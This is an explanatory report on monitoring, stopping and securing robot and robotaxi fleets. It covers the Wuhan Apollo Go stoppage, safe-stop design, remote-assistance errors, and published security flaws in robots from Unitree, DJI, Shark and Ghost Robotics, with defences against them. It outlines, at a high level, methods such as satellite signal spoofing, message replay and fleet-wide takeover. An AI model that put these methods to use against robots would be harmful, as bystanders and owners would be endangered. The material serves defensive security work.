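Passengers' accounts suggest that the first cars had stopped about 15 minutes earlier. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a woman named Zhou says she got in at about 8.30 p.m. The car repeatedly reported a problem and advised her not to open the door, then stopped on an elevated road after more than ten minutes. She eventually reached an agent, who promised to send a specialist, but nobody came in an hour and a half. Passing traffic police rescued her.

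A passenger named Lu was stuck on the city's Third Ring Road with lorries passing on both sides. When he called the number on the rear-seat screen, the system repeatedly hung up. He got through on another hotline and waited nearly an hour for the promised help, then called the police. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m., more than two hours after the first reports.

Lu also spoke to Jiemian News, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports from that account that the app kept showing his trip as active. Lu said the car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. If so, the car could still move and could perhaps have pulled over much earlier.

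Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Others left sooner, including one quoted in FintecDaily (2026) who pressed the emergency button after ten minutes, reached an agent within seconds and got out. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped taxis from behind.

When City News Service contacted Apollo Go, a customer-service agent said they knew of no wider fault and could look into a problem only if given a vehicle number. City News Service does not give the time of that conversation. Apollo Go staff were already working with the police on the roads that night, so part of the company knew about the stoppage. The agent either had not been told or would not say, although stranded passengers needed customer-service staff to know about it.

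The only official explanation published so far is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported on 23 July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details, and FintecDaily found the same in September.

There are two unconfirmed explanations. An automated message in Lu's car gave the cause as a "network issue", as did the agent who spoke to the passenger quoted by FintecDaily. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that lost communication between the cars and Baidu's systems was more likely than a failure of the driving software. He gave this opinion the day after the stoppage, with no investigation to draw on. The messages to passengers are also weak evidence, since customer-service staff often have little more than a script.

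The other explanation is that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop where they were and collect data. Carscoops attributes this to an unnamed source. NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site, calls it a preliminary finding reported by foreign media and says the final report was due by the end of May.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the link failed, the cars' response left them in traffic lanes. If engineers sent a command, the link was working, but the system lacked a check on each car's location and a limit on how many cars one command could reach. In either case, the cars should have pulled over before stopping, as Zhu also said.

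### China's response

On 14 April, three Chinese ministries ordered nationwide self-inspection and correction of road tests of automated vehicles, according to *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026), from the People's Government of Hunan Province. At the end of the month, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported that the authorities had also stopped issuing permits, so companies could not add driverless taxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to other cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended, but existing services elsewhere could continue.

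The Bloomberg News report of the suspension relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. In July, The Straits Times, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the safety review had ended in late June and that some cities were issuing permits again. Monika (2026), in *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*, reports a further permit on 1 December.

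From early July, Wuhan residents posted pictures of Apollo Go cars back on the road, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August, passengers could book rides in three districts, according to the Chinese news site iFeng. FintecDaily says these are outlying areas with simpler traffic, and that some users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

Suspending permits limits how many cars the next fault can stop, but does not change how they stop. A new mandatory national standard might change that. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that the drafters completed the version for approval on 16 June. The standard allows remote assistance, but the driving system must not rely on it to drive. If communication is unreliable or remote assistance fails, the car must handle the situation itself, for example by stopping safely.

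The industry ministry had published a draft of the rule in February, so it was not purely a reaction to the Wuhan stoppage. The consultation closed on 13 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026). Whether the rule would have prevented the stoppage depends on what counts as a safe stop. A car standing in the middle lane of an elevated road would meet the British definition of a minimal risk condition, because it is stable and stopped.

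### Machines that fall when the power is cut

Stop functions on industrial machines fall into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Category 0 suits most wheeled delivery robots, especially if they have brakes that spring shut when the power goes off.

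A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors, so cutting the power makes it fall. A 1.7-metre robot that starts at a 5-degree lean and topples like a rigid rod hits the ground after about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). A robot whose joints go limp would crumple and probably land at a lower speed, but anyone standing within 1.7 metres would still have only about a second to get out of the way.

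A four-legged robot is more stable than a two-legged one, but its motors usually hold up its weight. If the power is cut, a body half a metre above the ground drops in about 0.3 seconds. On a flat floor, the fall will mostly damage the robot, though it may occasionally trap someone's finger or foot. On stairs, the robot may tumble onto someone below.

Leaving the power on is also risky, because a humanoid with a fault in the software that controls its arms can stay on its feet and still hit someone. It is better for the robot to stop its arms, plant its feet, sit or kneel, and then switch off its motors. This takes several seconds and requires working sensors, motors and balance software, but the fault may be in any of these. The robot therefore also needs a separate circuit that cuts the power after a time limit, even if it hasn't finished these steps and may fall.

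The time a machine takes to sit down adds to the time its renewable permission takes to expire. If the permission lasts 10 seconds and sitting down takes four, the motors may still be running 14 seconds after the last renewal. For all of that time, bystanders have to stay where a falling machine can't hit them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025. ISO circulates working drafts within its committees and can change them before publication, so they do not give manufacturers a settled rule for stopping. It is hard to decide when a robot should stay powered to avoid a fall and when it should lose power even if it will fall. Because the standard is for industrial robots, it would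 not automatically apply to a humanoid in a shop or on a pavement.

### Buttons, phone numbers and recovery

A stop button on the machine works without a network, and a person standing beside a robot can press it faster than they can call anyone. But it is of little use on a moving car, and approaching a machine that is behaving erratically to press it is risky. Passers-by may press it as a joke and leave a robot in the middle of a crossing. The robot should therefore report that someone has pressed the button and should not drive off as soon as they release it. On a humanoid, the button should start the sitting sequence.

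Passengers in a driverless taxi need a button that makes the car pull over. In Wuhan the emergency button only started a call, and for some passengers the call failed.

Callers can wait a long time for an agent when many people need help at once. If 100 stranded passengers each need five minutes with an agent and ten agents are on duty, the last call ends after 50 minutes. One passenger in Wuhan took 30 minutes to get through, according to a post by the journalist Zeyi Yang, reproduced by Carscoops. The company could play a recorded announcement in every stopped car to tell all the passengers at once that it knows about the fault, whether they should stay inside and when to expect help.

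Police and firefighters need their own phone number, answered by staff who do not also handle requests from passengers or cars. Otherwise the surge in requests that strands the cars also blocks the hotline, as happened in San Francisco. Each unit should have this number and an identification code printed on it, large enough to read from a few metres away. That would save time in cases such as the one in Chandler.

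The calls can also help with detection. Call-centre software can count reports of stopped cars, as fleet software counts abnormal units, and alert monitoring staff when several arrive within minutes. An agent who treats each call as a separate case, as the one in Wuhan apparently did, will miss the pattern.

Someone then has to move the machines. If 20 crews each need half an hour per car, including the journey, clearing 100 cars takes two and a half hours. Traffic jams caused by the stopped cars would make it longer. The operator of a large fleet therefore gets most of the cars to drive on by themselves and sends crews only to the rest.

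In San Francisco, emergency workers had to move some of the stopped Waymo cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said the workers were becoming "a default roadside assistance" and called this untenable (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Moving cars takes police and fire crews away from the emergency, but they are often the first to arrive, and an ambulance can't wait for a tow truck. These crews need a way to move a car without the operator's network, such as manual controls or a brake release, and training in how to use it.

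Smaller robots are not always easier to move. Two people could probably lift a light one on to the pavement, but not one as heavy as Dot. If its brakes lock when it loses power, they would need a release lever to push it. A fallen humanoid is also dangerous to lift because it may start to get up. It needs a switch that disconnects the battery from the motors and that people can reach whichever side it has landed on.

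## Can the monitoring itself be deceived or taken over?

A channel that lets staff watch and stop a whole fleet gives the same power to anyone else who gets into it. Attackers who can't get in may still deceive staff by feeding a unit a false position or by sending messages that seem to come from it. Most documented cases come from security researchers testing their own machines. Reports of real misuse are rarer, but The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes one from 2024, in which hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums and used them to chase pets and shout racist slurs.

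### False positions

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and most receivers can't verify where they came from. A nearby transmitter can therefore overpower them with imitations that make the receiver calculate the wrong position.

In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The signals slowly shifted the yacht's apparent position, and the crew steered to correct a drift that did not exist. The chart showed the yacht on its planned course while it was turning away, and no alarm sounded. A robot that steers mainly by satellite would correct its course in the same way.

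An intruder can also interfere with a robot's satellite receiver. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a flaw in the app that controls the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could manage its sensors, including its satellite receiver, without logging in. They could also watch through its cameras, steer it and use its emergency stop. INCIBE does not say whether an intruder could enter a false position, or how many robots had the flaw. INCIBE listed no fix in July 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) still reported none in December.

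### Forged and replayed messages

False satellite signals mislead both the unit and the operator, whereas forged telemetry misleads only the operator. For example, the operator's map could show a stolen robot waiting at a kerb while it is in the back of a van. Instead of inventing data, an attacker can record messages during normal operation and resend them later. These will look normal unless something in them indicates when they were recorded.

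An earlier version of the Vision 60 allowed this kind of copying. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), the link between the robot and its controller had no encryption and no authentication (proof of who sent a message). An attacker could record genuine traffic, copy it and take full control of the robot by posing as the operator's tablet. The notice concerns commands sent to the robot, but without authentication the operator could not have verified the telemetry coming back either. INCIBE did not say how many robots were affected and listed no fix. Another flaw, which INCIBE published in 2026, let someone on the local network alter messages between the robot and its operator, then lock the operator out.

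The Shark robot vacuum shows how the same problem can affect many machines at once. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 extracted the digital certificate that identified one vacuum to the maker's cloud service. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that this certificate let its holder send and receive messages on the channels of any Shark device in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The holder could presumably have sent false status reports in another vacuum's name, but the attack tokay0 demonstrated was remote control of a second vacuum that he had bought.

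*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region in 24 hours, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a test message. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* notes that a response does not prove that an attacker could have controlled the device. Tom's Hardware reports that tokay0 told the maker, SharkNinja, on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja fixed its cloud service on 20 July, almost five months later and days after he went public.

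### Access to a whole fleet

Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums while trying to drive his own, a Romo made by the Chinese drone company DJI, with a game controller. His program connected to DJI's servers with the token that proved he owned his vacuum. The servers accepted the token but did not check which vacuums it was for, so any valid user could read every vacuum's messages (DroneXL, 2026). DJI encrypted the messages on their way to the server, but that does not protect them from another user who has logged in.

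The Verge's reporter watched the program list 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. DJI's power stations, which used the same servers, brought the total above 10,000. The vacuums reported every three seconds on which rooms they were cleaning, how far they had travelled and what obstacles they had met. Azdoufal needed only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum to see that it was in the living room with 80 per cent of its battery left. The program also produced an accurate floor plan of the home.

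By the time of this demonstration, DJI had blocked access to the camera and driving controls on the colleague's vacuum. The reporter therefore confirmed the telemetry access firsthand, but saw live video only from Azdoufal's own machine. Azdoufal says he had earlier tested the remote control and cameras with a friend.

DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January 2026 and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February. The first update missed some servers. About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that the problem was resolved. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found no evidence that customers' data was misused. DJI was slightly less firm with The Verge, attributing nearly all the activity to researchers "with only a handful of potential exceptions". It later paid one researcher $30,000 and fixed a separate flaw in the camera's PIN code,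 according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

The Romo held certificates under three security schemes by the time DJI published its account. If it already held them in January, they did not prevent a basic mistake on the servers. Another company, Energize Lab, made the same mistake. In October 2026 Azdoufal found he could reach what appeared to be all 68,000 of its active robots, along with 13 million conversations, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

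A maker can also leave a way in that the operator doesn't know about. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, shipped its Go1 robot dog with an undocumented remote-access service that started whenever the robot did. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure from the security research group AHA!, reports that anyone with the right key could use the service to take complete control of the robot. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that, without logging in, people could also see the dogs' locations and watch live video from any that were online.

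The service's records showed that 1,919 devices had connected at some point, but only two were active when the researchers looked, according to SecurityWeek. Unitree cancelled the key within two days of their report and later said it had shut the service down. It said hackers had obtained the key illegally and that such services were common among robots. The researchers could not tell whether Unitree had intended to watch its customers or had been careless, but in either case operators can't restrict or monitor a service they don't know about.

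In December 2026 a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON published a database with 255 records of robot flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could use 167 of them over a network without logging in, and that only 127 had a confirmed fix. The database counts published flaws, not attacks, and some makers may have fixed flaws without telling anyone.

### What each defence leaves open

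No single defence covers all three threats.

| Defence | False satellite signals | Forged or replayed telemetry | Takeover of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated, time-stamped messages | No help | Stop it unless the attacker has the key | Stop outsiders, but not users with too much access |
| Separate credentials, each limited to one unit | No help | Limit it to one unit | Limit it to one unit, except through staff accounts |
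| Tracker with its own power and radio | Little help if it uses the same satellites | Shows that the unit is elsewhere | Shows where the unit goes but can't stop it |
| Checks against independent sensors | Catch sudden shifts but can miss slow ones | Catch it if one sensor is outside the unit | Little help |
| Limit on units per command | No help | No help | Slows it down |
| Two-person approval | No help | No help, and staff may act on false data | Stops one stolen staff account from commanding the fleet |

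To authenticate a message, the sender adds a short code calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation, and the codes will not match if anyone has changed the message. With a 128-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. An attacker could still record a valid message and send it again, so each message also needs a timestamp and a sequence number, both included in the code's calculation. The receiver rejects any message that is more than a few seconds old or has a number it has already received.

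Time stamps are only as accurate as the units' clocks. A clock that drifts by 20 parts in a million is off by 1.7 seconds after a day, so units have to reset theirs regularly. Some take the time from satellites, so false signals can shift their clocks as well as their calculated positions. Taking the time from the operator's server in an authenticated message is safer. Even with a correct clock, a unit that has calculated the wrong position will send it with a valid code.

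A separate credential for each unit helps only if the server also limits what that credential can reach. The Shark vacuum had its own certificate, and Azdoufal had his own token. Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester quoted by Rogerson, called the Shark flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure", meaning that the system checked who was connecting but not what they were allowed to do. Delivery robots stand unattended in the street, so an operator should assume that someone will eventually take one apart and extract its key. If the server limits that key to its own robot, the thief gains control only of the robot they already have. Staff accounts are harder to limit because staff need to reach many units.

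A tracker with its own battery, receiver and mobile connection keeps reporting when the unit's main computer is off or under someone else's control. If its battery holds 11 watt-hours and each report uses 20 joules, it can send about 2,000 reports, enough for two weeks at one every ten minutes. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can travel 900 metres between reports, so the tracker should report more often once someone raises an alarm. It should also use a separate account, because an intruder in the main one could otherwise hide both positions. A thief can remove the tracker, and false satellite signals will probably deceive both it and the unit. Checking the reported position against a rough one from nearby phone masts would reveal a large error but not a small one.

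Comparing satellite position with wheel turns catches sudden false signals but can miss a slow shift like the one that misled the yacht's crew. Someone who controls the unit's computer can falsify all its sensor readings together, so at least one source has to be outside the unit, such as the tracker or a reader at the depot gate.

The operator's software can detect replayed video by sending an unpredictable command, such as to turn the camera to one of 16 angles picked at random. An old recording has a 1 in 16 chance of showing the right angle, and a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing so three times in a row. This test does not expose an intruder who controls the unit itself, since they can turn the camera as commanded.

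A limit on how many units one account can command gives staff time to notice an intruder. If the server allows 20 units a minute, commanding 7,000 vacuums takes almost six hours. If staff notice after 15 minutes, the intruder has taken control of 300. The limit also delays genuine orders, since telling 1,000 cars to pull over would take 50 minutes. It doesn't stop an intruder from watching, so the server needs a similar limit on how many units' data one account can read.

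The limit also fails if an attack spreads directly between robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw in four Unitree models that would let an infected robot take over others within Bluetooth range. If each infected robot infected another every ten minutes, one infection could grow to more than 1,000 in 100 minutes, provided enough robots were close together. Nobody has demonstrated an attack on that scale. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme used two robots in one room to demonstrate a similar attack on Unitree's G1 humanoid in 2026. Unitree added a missing ownership check to its cloud service within about two months of his report.

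For urgent orders that exceed the limit, the operator can require approval from two people with separate accounts. Each unit should verify both approvals before it acts, because if only the staff's control screen enforces the rule, an intruder can bypass it by connecting to the server with their own program, as Azdoufal did. Two people can still approve a harmful order if forged telemetry makes the whole fleet look faulty. Waiting for a second approval takes time, so one person should be able to stop a single car.

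### The privacy objection

Continuous video from homes and streets is surveillance even if no intruder ever sees it. Ullrich, Classen and colleagues wrote in *Vacuums in the Cloud* that robot vacuums put "eyes and ears" into formerly private spaces and sent what they gathered to the cloud. Sims adds in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that makers, and possibly their employees, can have the same access that alarmed people in the DJI case. Unlike a vacuum's owner, who at least chose to buy it, people on a pavement have not agreed to be filmed. A thousand delivery robots, each filming for ten hours, would record 10,000 hours of street life a day.

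Companies may also keep footage longer than people expect, or use it for something else. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that Google retrieved video from a Nest doorbell for an abduction investigation, although earlier reports had suggested that the footage no longer existed. Few people would object to that use, but Amazon faced a backlash when it advertised its Ring cameras as a way to find lost dogs, and this apparently led the company to end a partnership with a police surveillance firm (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

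The usual reply is that monitoring doesn't require continuous video. The unit can analyse its own camera images and send only a short message such as "path blocked". It keeps only the last minute of video in memory, and if it raises an alarm, it sends that minute plus the next two. With two alarms in a ten-hour day, staff receive six minutes of video, or 1 per cent of the day's footage. With seven false alarms an hour, as in the earlier vision-language example, they would receive 21 minutes of every hour. Reducing false alarms therefore protects privacy as well as saving staff time.

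Local processing protects people only if the data stays on the unit. DroneXL praised the Romo in 2025 for storing room maps on the device, but The Verge's reporter watched one transmit an accurate floor plan. If staff can open a live view after an alarm, an intruder with the same access can too. A stricter design would let only the unit start a video connection, limit each connection to a few minutes, and have the camera's power circuit turn on a light.

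Staff lose evidence in return. If they learn of a fault 15 minutes after it began, a one-minute memory no longer includes its start. They can't check on each unit periodically, and engineers can't study what the detector missed, because the unit has already deleted the pictures it classified as normal. In Tallinn in 2020, the robot company's representative was persuaded by camera footage that its robot had hit the bus. A unit that keeps video only after an alarm would have had no footage of the collision if its software had failed to register it.

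An operator can recover some of this evidence by storing a day's encrypted video on the unit and letting staff retrieve it only after a reported incident, with a second person's approval. That would help with complaints that arrive hours later, like the one from the injured bus passenger in Tallinn in 2026. But if the unit is stolen or sinks in a harbour, the recording is lost too.

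## What does a complete monitoring system look like, and what does the law require?

A complete monitoring system has four layers. Onboard safety checks act within about a second. A fleet service compares units and keeps records, monitoring staff decide unclear cases, and field crews fetch machines that cannot move.

The checks on the unit should run on a small separate computer with its own power supply and its own connection to the brakes. This computer controls only whether the unit may keep moving, not its steering or route. It also needs at least one sensor of its own, because if it took the unit's position from the navigation software, it would repeat that software's mistakes. The geofence in Orlando failed this way because one wrong entry had misplaced both the fence and the flight paths.

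The fleet service is software on the operator's servers. It checks for heartbeats, compares each unit with its peers, counts how many look abnormal at once, and groups and ranks the alarms before a person sees them. It also stores the recordings that engineers need afterwards. A single fault can disconnect every unit from the service at once, so each unit should be able to stop safely without it.

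Staff deal with what the software cannot interpret, such as a police cordon or a crowd around a robot. They can also call a fire station or halt a software update, which no unit can do. Field crews are the slowest layer, but only they can lift a robot off its side or sweep up broken glass.

### What the unit has to decide alone

Some decisions cannot wait for a person. Suppose a picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach a remote assistant who is already looking at the screen, the assistant needs two seconds to judge it, and the answer takes another 0.3 seconds to return. In those 2.6 seconds, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 4 metres, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 36 metres. If the assistant first needs 30 seconds to open the alarm, the robot travels about 49 metres before the answer arrives.

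The unit therefore has to brake for people, stop at the edge of its area, respond to a lost link and reject dangerous instructions by itself. It also has to filter the data it sends. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sensors in one German research project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. At 30 km/h that is about 2.2 gigabits a second, far too much for a mobile connection. Rerouting a unit, calling the police or sending a crew can wait for a person if the unit has first stopped somewhere safe.

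In 2026 several American companies told Senator Edward J. Markey how long their messages take. The table lists the one-way delays that his office reported.

| Company | Average | Worst case | Distance at 50 km/h during the longest delay listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 6.9 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not listed | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not listed | 3.5 m |
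| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed | 2.8 m |
| Motional, car to staff | 300 ms | Not listed | 4.2 m |
| Motional, staff to car | 80 ms | Not listed | 1.1 m |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms | 4.6 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | None given | None given | – |

Waymo describes its figures as medians, so half of its messages take longer. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

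For remote assistance, network delay is usually the smaller part of the problem. In the example, cutting the one-way delay from 300 to 100 milliseconds would shorten the car's 36 metres of travel by less than 6 metres, because the car covers most of that distance while the person is thinking. The delay hardly matters if the car is already stopped when it requests advice, but it matters much more when a person steers. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), so its delay figures would have been among the most useful, but it didn't provide any.

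Several companies also told Markey that a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time will usually pull over. His office points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place without advice.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany describe a system with two monitors on the car and a remote command centre from which people oversee several cars. The monitors check the car's perception software, which turns camera images and laser scans into a list of nearby objects.

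The function monitor compares the lists of objects from several neural networks that use different sensors. It checks only objects inside a "safe zone" around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Comparing everything would raise constant alarms, because a laser scanner detects objects farther away than a camera does. The monitor raises an alarm if the lists differ on an object's type, distance or dimensions by more than the limits the engineers set from a hazard analysis.

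The anomaly monitor uses methods such as autoencoders to detect scenes unlike those the networks were trained on. A cyclist doing a wheelie might trigger it, even though the networks were trained on many images of bicycles.

An alarm from either monitor goes first to a component on the car that chooses a response and starts recording the sensor data. If one network disagrees with the rest, the car ignores it and continues with the others. If the whole scene is unfamiliar, the car is supposed to switch from its neural networks to a simpler program. That program groups laser points into clusters and classifies each cluster by size and shape, for example treating a cylinder as a pedestrian. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop.

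When the car cannot resolve the problem, it alerts the command centre, and a person there becomes responsible for control and safety. The person sees live camera and laser data and can change the driving mode, trigger an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. Responsibility returns to the car only after the person confirms that the problem is over.

This arrangement is weakest when responsibility passes from the car to a person. If that happens as soon as the car sends an alert, nobody is in charge while the alert is delayed or waiting in a queue, as requests did in San Francisco. It would be safer for the car to remain responsible until a person accepts the alert, and to stop if nobody does.

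The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they stuck a poster of a car on a box and put the box in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the laser network recognised no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop.

To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The networks had not trained on people in that position, so the monitor raised an alarm, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. The researchers then retrained the perception network on the recording. On the next run, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm.

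The paper's abstract overstates the testing by calling it "extensive vehicle testing". Both tests were demonstrations, and the researchers published no detection rate, false alarm rate or detection delay. They tested each monitor separately and did not test the automatic switch to the simpler program. They plan trials on public roads.

The function monitor also had only two networks to compare. If their outputs differed, there was no majority to identify the faulty network so that the car could continue with the other, and the only sensible response was to stop.

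The second run with the person on the ground should also be interpreted with some caution. Once the anomaly monitor accepts a scene, avoiding the person depends on the ordinary driving software. The researchers report that the network recognised the pedestrian and that no emergency stop occurred, but they do not describe how the car then avoided the person. An operator that retrains its detectors on recorded anomalies should check that the unit now behaves correctly in each case, since the absence of an alarm shows only that the scene has become familiar to the monitor.

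Comparing sensors helps only if they detect the same thing. In Tallinn, a lit billboard may have interfered with the delivery robot's view of the traffic lights. A laser scanner could not have provided a check, because it does not detect the colour of a signal.

### One stray robot, step by step

The next example shows how all four layers apply to an imaginary delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second. The times are assumptions in line with the earlier calculations.

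| Time | What happens | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A tall building reflects satellite signals, and the robot's position starts to slide | – |
| 3 s | The robot turns into an alley just before the correct street | – |
| 5 s | The safety computer finds a gap of more than 6 metres between the satellite position and the wheel count, and brakes | Unit |
| 7 s | The robot is standing still, about 4 metres into the alley, and sends an alarm with its last minute of video | Unit |
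| 8 s | The service finds two similar alarms from the same corner that week and tells nearby robots to slow down there | Fleet service |
| 40 s | A remote assistant opens the alarm | Staff |
| 1 min 10 s | The assistant compares a shop sign in the video with the map, corrects the position and proposes a way back | Staff |
| 1 min 15 s | The robot checks the proposed route with its own sensors and sets off | Unit |
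| 2 min 15 s | The robot has gained less than 10 metres in a minute, which triggers a second alarm | Fleet service |
| 3 min | The assistant sees a wheel caught in a drain cover and sends a crew | Staff |
| 25 min | The crew frees the wheel and checks it for damage | Field crew |
| 30 min | The robot is back in service, and engineers have the recording | Field crew and fleet service |

The detection delay is eight seconds, but recovery takes half an hour. The robot stands still for most of that time, so delays in the slower layers don't add much danger.

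If the link had failed at 7 seconds, the robot would still have stopped. The fleet service would have noticed that its heartbeats had stopped, and the crew could have gone to its last reported position, a few metres from where it stood. Without the comparison on the unit, the map would have shown the robot on the correct street, and the operator might have learned of the error only when the customer complained.

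### Waiting for the unit to ask

In this example, nobody watches the robot until an alarm arrives. Waymo works the same way, and its cars can use or reject the advice they receive from remote assistants. The company says these assistants are unlike airline dispatchers, who follow each flight from start to finish.

Continuous watching would need many more people. In the 1973 prison-camera experiment, participants could watch up to nine screens without missing more events. At nine screens per person, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 333 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70 or so. They would also get tired and miss rare events, whereas a person who responds to a request at least knows there is something to look at.

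As Koopman warned, a unit that fails to detect its own fault will not request help. The operator therefore also needs signals that don't depend on the unit's self-diagnosis, such as missed heartbeats, lack of progress, comparison with other units and reports from the public.

An operator can also measure how often units fail to report faults by having staff check units at random moments and count the faults that triggered no alarm. If staff make 3,000 checks and find none, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that at most about one unit in 1,000 has an unreported fault at any moment. At 20 seconds per check, this takes about 17 hours of work. If staff miss 30 per cent of the faults present in the units they check, the limit rises to about one in 700. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, about four could then have unreported faults at once.

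School bus cameras provide an outside check of this kind. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing, and many buses carry cameras that photograph any vehicle that drives past. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

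In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars for a software update, which it said it had finished installing in November. On 9 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether the update worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo's cars had presumably driven past many buses without registering an error. The bus cameras did not share the cars' software, so they could record what the cars had missed.

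### When staff make the mistake

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, though nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account in preliminary findings.

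The safety board has not explained the answer. Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection had shown the assistant an outdated picture, or whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the reason, because the assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still. A missing licence also seems unlikely, because Waymo told Markey that the assistants who may hold only a local licence are those abroad.

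Other traffic may have misled the assistant. Three human drivers had passed the bus before the car sent its question, and a fourth passed before the answer came. This is speculation, but a person who looks at an unfamiliar scene for a few seconds may well follow other drivers.

The case also weakens the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject an instruction to drive into a wall because its sensors show the wall. A wrong answer is much harder to reject when the car requested help because its own data did not settle the question. The software should at least weigh the harm from each mistake. Waiting unnecessarily behind a parked bus wastes a minute, while passing one that is loading could kill a child. If the car's own cameras suggest flashing lights, one person's "no" should not be enough to override them. A second assistant would help less than it seems,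 because both would see the same picture.

Two crashes in Chicago in March 2026 show that a person and a set of sensors can both fail when faced with the same material. On 24 March, a Coco delivery robot broke through the glass of a bus shelter. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), an article posted by GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a Coco vice-president's explanation that dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote worker chose to steer round one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. The worker's decision did not correct the sensors' error, presumably because the glass was just as hard to see on a screen.

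A Serve Robotics robot had smashed another shelter shortly before. GRASP Lab dates that crash to 22 March and Popular Science to 23 March. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at once, and that normally when one fails the others catch the error.

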